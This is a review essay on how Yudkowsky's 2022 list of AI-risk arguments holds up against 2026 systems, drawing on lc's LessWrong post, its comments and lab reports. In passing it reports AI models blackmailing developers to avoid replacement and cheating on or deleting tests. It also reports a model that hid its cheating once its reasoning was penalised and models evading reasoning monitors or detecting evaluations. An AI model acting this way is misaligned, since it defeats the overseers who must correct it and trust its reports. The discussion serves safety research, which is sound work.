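"The simple case for AI catastrophe, in four steps" (2026) was written by someone who thought existing introductions were worse than they needed to be. Its steps are that companies are building AIs that will surpass people at nearly everything of economic or military importance, that many of these AIs will pursue goals in the real world, that nobody can specify or verify those goals, and that this "can all end very badly". The essay leaves out pivotal acts, the first critical try and the analogy with evolution. Like Ngo in 2020, it supports the second step mainly with incentives. For example, an AI that runs a factory is worth more to its owner than one that only gives advice about it. The essay also cites laboratory tests in which AI models tried to blackmail their developers to avoid being replaced, a kind of evidence that neither Ngo nor Yudkowsky had when they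 wrote. The author admits that the essay is longer than the simplest case should be, but a newcomer can follow every step without knowing the field's vocabulary. Its conclusion is also far more modest than Yudkowsky's. Christiano, Shah and most of the other critics of his list already believed that AI could end very badly, but they disputed his near-certainty that it would.

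## Rereading the list in 2026 against four years of AI systems

When Yudkowsky published his list in 2022, he used GPT-3 as his example of a large language model. By the spring of 2026, AI agents could search a program for security flaws unattended, so readers could compare at least some of the 43 items with real systems. In April, a LessWrong writer who posts as lc went through the list item by item to make that comparison.

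### What lc accepted and rejected

lc, who isn't an alignment researcher and had met the arguments as a newcomer in 2022, read the replies from that year, asked people who knew the field better for comments, and looked through alignment research published since. Wherever an item seemed to imply something about present-day models, lc judged it by how those models behave. Items that needed little comment got a tick. lc passed over the last seven, on the state of the field, for lack of first-hand experience.

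Most of the technical items concern AIs far more powerful than any that existed in April 2026, so the models that existed then were indirect evidence at best. lc thought some of the predicted problems should already be visible in them. One reviewer disagreed, expecting AGI to come from a new kind of system, in which case people could learn little from how current ones behave.

lc still agreed with most of the list. Items 1, 2, 5 and 14 got plain ticks, and lc accepted the core of item 3, on the first critical try. On item 13, about problems that appear late, lc sided with Yudkowsky against Christiano, who seemed to have overlooked a sentence in which Yudkowsky had already granted his point. Item 16 got a tick with a reservation. Language models don't appear to pursue the target of their training at all, so lc wanted a further reason to expect that future AIs will single-mindedly maximise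 anything.

The first item lc judged probably wrong was item 4, that people can't simply decide not to build AGI. As evidence, lc cited the opinions of Yudkowsky and Soares themselves, whose 2025 book calls for an international ban. The resources needed to train a leading model had also grown exponentially since 2022, and making and running such models required close cooperation among many hundreds of thousands of people. lc concluded that governments could delay development for more than two years if they were serious, even if algorithms kept improving.

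lc's main objection to item 6 was to the term "pivotal act", which suggests one dramatic deed. A limited AI might instead help to convince lawmakers of the danger or to align its own successor, and neither task needs the same abilities as burning the world's GPUs. Yudkowsky considers such help far too little, but lc thought he should have explained why, because the term leads readers to overestimate how powerful an AI must be to be useful.

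lc was blunter about item 8, where Yudkowsky says that whatever lets a system drive red cars also lets it drive blue ones. "This just turned out to be wrong," lc wrote, at least in the way that matters. AI companies were spending billions of dollars on practice environments for particular skills, and a model improved much faster at the skill it practised than at everything else. Developers could use the same method to train skills that help with safety, such as noticing when another model has cheated.

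lc's answer to item 30, that people can't check any plan good enough to save the world, came from security research. Models were much better at it than lc was, yet they did basically nothing that lc wouldn't have understood if they had explained each step. Much of their advantage came from speed, patience and numbers. This is a good counterexample to the idea that people can check only work they could have done themselves. But those models were apparently trying to help, and Yudkowsky is worried about one that is trying to fool its checker.

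On corrigibility, lc was torn. The agents of 2026 were clever enough to understand why a system with a goal might resist correction, but they accepted new instructions mid-task and dropped the old ones. A commenter thought it was too early to tell, because current systems aren't very coherent and may resist correction more as they become more coherent.

lc's broadest complaint was about adjectives. In items 10 and 12, Yudkowsky makes statements that are hard to deny, but much of the argument depends on phrases such as "sufficiently powerful" and "far out-of-distribution", and he never says how powerful or how far. It is true, for example, that GPT-5.4 is harder to align than GPT-3. But nobody needs the methods used on GPT-3 to work on GPT-5.4. Developers need the methods used on GPT-5.2 to work on GPT-5.4, then on GPT-5.5, and so on.

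Whether that approach succeeds depends on how powerful a system people can build before current methods fail, and lc found no answer to this in the list. The criticism is fair, but the people who rely on small steps don't know that limit either. lc acknowledged that their plan might be unworkable.

### How Christiano's predictions fared

lc concluded that four years of progress had been "kinder to Paul's predictions than to Eliezer's". The best example is Christiano's reply to item 11, in which he expected early powerful AIs to train on small tasks with quick feedback and then use those skills in large projects alongside people. lc thought this described quite well how companies trained and used their models in 2026.

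Later figures also fit. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents were much better at some kinds of work than others, and humans remained central.

lc was also frustrated that Yudkowsky so often made no testable prediction when the people he was arguing with did. Yudkowsky's usual defence is that someone can know where a rocket will land without being able to predict its path. lc answered that some of his opponents had predicted the path rather well and still disagreed with him about the landing.

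A commenter found one checkable prediction. A September 2022 question on Yudkowsky's account at the forecasting site Manifold was whether anyone would, by the end of 2026, find a useful pattern in a language model's internals with a meaning that would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science researchers in 2006. He bet the probability down to 25 per cent. The commenter warned that a "no" would be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that people can't read the patterns or that they contain nothing new.

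Another commenter thought lc was too generous to Christiano, who had apparently lost a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad. A few days earlier, Christiano had told this commenter that he now gave a slow takeoff, by his own definition, only a 40 per cent chance. That is a significant change, since he had long argued that a slow takeoff was more likely, and several of his disagreements with the list depend on that view. He could still be right about how companies will train AI while being wrong about how fast it will transform the economy.

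The same commenter said that the accurate forecaster was basically just Christiano. Rohin Shah objected that he and others had agreed with Christiano's predictions at the time. Around 2018 or 2019, Shah had found it completely implausible that an AI would improve itself within days or months before anyone had seen anything comparable. People now said that MIRI had never forecast this and had only declined to rule it out. Shah didn't know whether that was true, but he said he had spent a lot of time on what Yudkowsky and MIRI had written and "would have made bad predictions" if he had trusted his understanding of it.

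Someone replied that Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on AI risk explicitly leaves takeoff speed open, though it stresses preparing for the fastest plausible case. The qualification had been in print for a decade, yet an expert reader still expected MIRI to believe in a sudden takeoff. Readers evidently infer an author's beliefs from what the author emphasizes as well as from what the author asserts.

A harder test of Christiano's predictions has only recently begun. He expected that once AIs could double the pace of AI research, they would also be able to speed up alignment greatly. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* discusses a study of Anthropic by METR, a group that evaluates the risks of AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's AI had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, though the figure could be anywhere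 from 1.3 to 3 times. AI itself probably caused most of the acceleration.

It is much less clear that alignment has also sped up. OpenAI recorded 77 per cent more working weeks on safety and alignment in September than in January, but the increase came from new staff and researchers who moved from other work. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that he expects AI to contribute significantly to alignment, but probably not fast enough to make it safe to speed up training as much as possible. His view is closer to Vanessa Kosoy's doubts than to Christiano's hopes.

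One of lc's commenters was more optimistic, saying published results on automated safety research were already stronger than those on automated work to make AI more capable. Safety experiments often need less computing power, so an automated researcher can try many more of them. Someone replied that the examples weren't the kind of work needed to align a superintelligence, and neither wanted to repeat that whole argument.

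### What the defenders said the items meant

Many of the comments were about what Yudkowsky had meant. When a critic and a defender disagree about this, the critic may have read carelessly, Yudkowsky may have left something out, or the defender may be supplying a meaning that nobody had in mind at the time. Records from before 2026 help distinguish these explanations.

lc read item 4 carelessly. A defender quoted the rest of the item, where Yudkowsky says that restraint by the powerful only delays AGI unless progress in both hardware and software stops "across the whole Earth". Someone who believes this can consistently ask for a worldwide ban, so the 2025 book doesn't contradict the item. lc and Yudkowsky may still disagree about how long governments could maintain a ban.

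Item 32, on imitating human text, is different because the list leaves out context that readers need. lc gave no verdict and invited readers to judge the item by the models they had. A defender explained that Yudkowsky was arguing against a plan to build safe AI by having it imitate people, which researchers discussed more in 2022. The defender added that current models no longer learn by imitation alone. Yudkowsky had confirmed much the same reading of the item under his own post in June 2022, so it wasn't invented later. But the item doesn't include that reading, and Christiano, Hubinger and Lawsen had already had trouble with it.

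The longest argument was about item 8. A defender said Yudkowsky obviously knows a system can be superb at chess and useless at everything else. On this reading, he means that an AI able to do the work people need from it, such as alignment research or a pivotal act, will also be good at things they would rather it couldn't do. The defender added that companies were training AIs to write software and do AI research, exactly the skills that worried people, and had little idea how to make one good at alignment.

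lc replied that this was a different argument. It might be hard or unprofitable to train AIs for safety work, but that doesn't make it impossible to train them for safety work without also teaching them to take over the world. If skills carried over so readily, lc asked, why did companies pay for practice in so many fields rather than train on mathematics alone and let the model become a good lawyer? The defender thought that a model trained only on mathematics would soon stop improving even at mathematics, because it would fit its exercises too closely.

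A third participant leaned towards lc's view. When OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which learn by practice to work through a problem before answering, this person had been slightly surprised by how little the practice helped with other tasks. The defender then argued that the strengths of models within one generation depend on what each company chose to train, but that each new generation is better at nearly everything. If so, lc was right about models of the same generation, and Yudkowsky was right about successive generations. Nobody in the thread had numbers, though lc assumed that the companies had measured how much practice in one field helps in others.

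The defender's version of item 8 predates the list. Yudkowsky used the comparison with cars in chats in 2021 to answer Ngo's hope for an AI that is brilliant at science but harmless. The list repeats the comparison without mentioning that hope.

In item 19, Yudkowsky says that no known method makes an AI care about particular things in the world rather than its own inputs. lc had tried to refute this using a conversation with the AI model Claude. A defender objected that nobody knew whether the preference Claude expressed was really about the world, and that nobody had a reliable way to instil a preference chosen in advance. lc agreed that the rebuttal attacked a strawman and replaced it with a complaint that Yudkowsky's argument was somehow irritating, like the claim that language models can't be intelligent because they "just" predict the next word.

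Another commenter thought this defence of item 19 relied on claims that belong to other items, namely that nobody knows what is inside an AI (item 25) and that nobody can reliably put a chosen property there (item 17). Item 19 was supposed to add a separate difficulty, that AIs tend to care about appearances, and the commenter thought this was false. Newer models passed programming tests by deleting them less often than earlier models had, so developers can apparently push an AI's preferences away from the appearance of success and towards actual success.

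The same commenter admitted that developers might only have shifted the preference from one appearance to another, but saw no reason to expect this. The defender was not confident about which kind of preference models have, but stood by the two claims about ignorance and control. This defence is also old: Yudkowsky stressed in 2022 that the difficulty was in aiming at a particular thing chosen in advance. But if item 19 means only that, it adds little to item 17.

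The defence of item 12, on problems that arise at high intelligence, has the same weakness. A commenter said Yudkowsky was simply spelling out a basic point so that everyone would have it clearly in mind. The text supports this reading, since he says only that new problems "may" appear. But a claim that modest adds little support for the view that extinction is nearly certain, as lc originally complained.

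Another commenter strengthened item 12 without assuming a sudden leap in ability. In this commenter's example, the danger from an AI follows the shape of ReLU, a function that is flat at zero and then rises in a straight line. If AI starts at −50 on the horizontal axis and moves one unit a month, anyone measuring the danger will see nothing for 50 months, even though ability grows at a steady rate throughout. GPT-6 might pass every safety test, and GPT-6.2 might cheat on the tests and tamper with the training of its successors. An unbroken record of success with small steps, like the one lc relied on, would not show where the danger begins to rise.

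Newcomers were still confused about the premises that Yudkowsky had told readers to know beforehand. One reader thought the orthogonality thesis had turned out to be false because the AIs people build have fairly humanlike aims. Another reader explained that the thesis is only about which minds are possible. A third complained that the thesis has a weak and a strong version, and that essentially everyone new to the field misunderstands it and then distrusts the rest of the literature.

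The list itself, or something Yudkowsky said by June 2022, supports each of the defenders' readings of items 4, 8, 19 and 32, so there is little sign that the defenders were rewriting his views. Items 8 and 32 are flawed mostly because the list gives his answers without the questions they answered, which defenders had to supply four years later.

### The list as a measure of progress

The 2026 post *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* uses Yudkowsky's list to measure how far the field has come since 2022, when most researchers had not yet begun to think about aligning language models specifically. It calls the list a well-known summary of the field. That is generous, since other researchers disputed much of the list at the time, and it could make progress look greater than it was, because answers to objections that most people never accepted would also count as progress.

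The post is built around a scale of difficulty by Chris Olah of Anthropic, which runs from trivial problems to impossible ones. Between them are the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP, an open question in computer science. The author compares the work put into each. Making steam engines safe took perhaps 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries, and rocketry up to the end of Apollo took about 3.5 million. AI safety had received between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years by 2026, with a middle estimate of 10,000.

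The author guesses that alignment is about 10 to 20 per cent done. If that took 10,000 person-years and the rest is equally hard, the whole job would take 50,000 to 100,000. That is more than the steam engine took and far less than Apollo, which matches the author's own ranking. The comparison is very rough, because the percentage is the author's judgement and the estimates of effort came from AI models. For AI safety, ChatGPT gave 3,500 to 7,900 person-years on one attempt and 12,000 to 26,000 on another.

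The author also answers the "sharp left turn", the idea that methods which control weaker AIs will fail on much cleverer ones. Its proponents tend to assume that a method for motivating a mind must be too complex for that mind to understand. The author offers a personal counterexample, having learned from *The Selfish Gene* as a teenager how hormones such as oxytocin make people love their families, and being happily married with a child anyway. Yet the author has never donated sperm, which would spread more genes. The example supports both sides, because understanding a motive needn't destroy it, and the motive isn't the one that evolution selected for.

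The author's estimate of the risk had fallen over about five years, mainly because of how language models turned out. But the author still expects the work to be unfinished when superintelligence arrives, and wants to more than double the field's growth rate and, if possible, gain extra time. Someone can therefore reject much of Yudkowsky's list and still think that humanity is behind schedule in preparing for superintelligence.

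### Item 27: penalising what a model thinks

Experiments from 2026 can help show whether an item on Yudkowsky's list is true, but not whether he faithfully recorded what people had been saying. He could have recorded a mistaken argument accurately or distorted a sound one.

Item 27 has the clearest new evidence. In it, Yudkowsky says that training an AI against a detector of hostile thoughts rewards partly better thoughts and partly thoughts that are harder to detect. In October 2026, Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, present this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

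Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). During the run, words related to cheating became 61 per cent rarer in the model's reasoning, while signs of cheating in its answers became 26 per cent more common. The share of its cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 per cent to about 36.4 per cent. If the amount of cheating also rose by 26 per cent, the number of unmentioned cases roughly quadrupled. In a similar run where the penalty couldn't reach the reasoning, the model continued to mention its cheating about as often as before.

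The comparison run makes it likely that the penalty caused the silence. This supports the part of item 27 about thoughts becoming harder to detect, and there is no sign that the model's intentions improved. But the run was small and unconnected with any model Google released, and the model was cheating at tasks rather than planning to harm anyone. The penalty applied to written reasoning, whereas a detector could read the network's internals, which might be harder to fool.

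lc had ticked item 27 but added that the heads of the leading labs understood the problem. Google's stated policy bears this out. Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes the company as saying that it avoids training directly against its monitors. Its accident shows that developers can do so without meaning to. He also notes that Argon can often get past a monitor of its reasoning when it has a motive to, though its performance on hard tasks suffers.

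### Item 15: gains that come too fast

In item 15, Yudkowsky expects AI's abilities to jump and many of the conditions that keep its behaviour in line to fail at the same time. lc replied that no such jump had happened by April 2026 and that systems had only gradually become more powerful. But that same month, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, described strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability, mostly because of reasoning models.

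In November, OpenAI released pretraining loss figures that showed a sharper change. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before developers train it further by trial and reward, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's own code, which is like guessing among 2.7 equally likely next words or symbols. A recent model scored about 0.76, which is like guessing among 2.1.

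In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Getting from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the old pace, but would take about one at the new pace.

The data have the same shape as Kosoy's model of takeoff, in which the rate of improvement suddenly increases but the level of AI doesn't jump. In her model, the increase comes from AI designed to improve itself, but OpenAI attributes its acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives a similar explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then benefited from two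 years of accumulated research at once. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worried the bend might be an artefact of how OpenAI measured loss, but Mowshowitz doubted it.

Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it leaves out everything a model learns from the later stage of training by reward. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his post, includes his comparison of OpenAI's models:

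| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models had nearly the same loss but very different abilities, and GPT-4.5 was weaker than o3 despite its lower loss. A graph of loss alone would have shown almost no progress while the models improved a great deal.

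It is also hard to predict from a new model's loss what it will be able to do. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and groundbreaking results began when it moved to the model that scored about 0.76. Pachocki says it was not at all clear beforehand that such abilities would appear at that point. Yudkowsky commented on the graph that "Not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear where. A modest fall in loss came with a large change in what the model could do, which fits the commenter's ReLU picture.

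None of these figures bears directly on the more frightening half of item 15, that good behaviour will break down when abilities grow quickly. The best recent evidence on that claim is mixed. Anthropic's larger models score lower for misaligned behaviour in its automated tests, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 down to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But such scores are becoming harder to trust. Kaplan warns that models are getting better at noticing when someone is testing them. Pachocki expects this to continue as loss falls, and today's methods of checking alignment to become less reliable.

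### Item 16: whether training instils its target

Yudkowsky argues in item 16 that training an AI on a target doesn't make that target its goal. His main evidence is that humans don't care about spreading their genes. Two experiments on language models are closer to AI training, and they suggest that what a model learns can depend on the circumstances.

*Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts work from 2025 in which Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model to write insecure code. The model then became broadly immoral, recommending theft and naming Hitler as its favourite historical figure. Yudkowsky was among those who saw hope in this, since a few good examples might likewise make a model broadly good.

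Then, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic responded by training a version of Claude on the most badly flawed practice tasks they could find. It readily cheated on tests, but it still refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet, much like the ordinary version. However, the researchers could get it to do such things when they told it that someone would grade its response and made the grader easy to see. The training had instilled behaviour that depended on whether the model thought it was being graded, rather than the behaviour its developers wanted or a general tendency to do harm. This fits item 16, since the model didn't just take on the aim behind its training tasks. But the researchers had chosen bad tasks on purpose, so the result is weak evidence about how often ordinary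 training goes wrong.

In December, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduced a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers checked it on several models and kinds of training, and hope such measurements will help test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. In 2022, readers of item 16 had little to test beyond the analogy with evolution.
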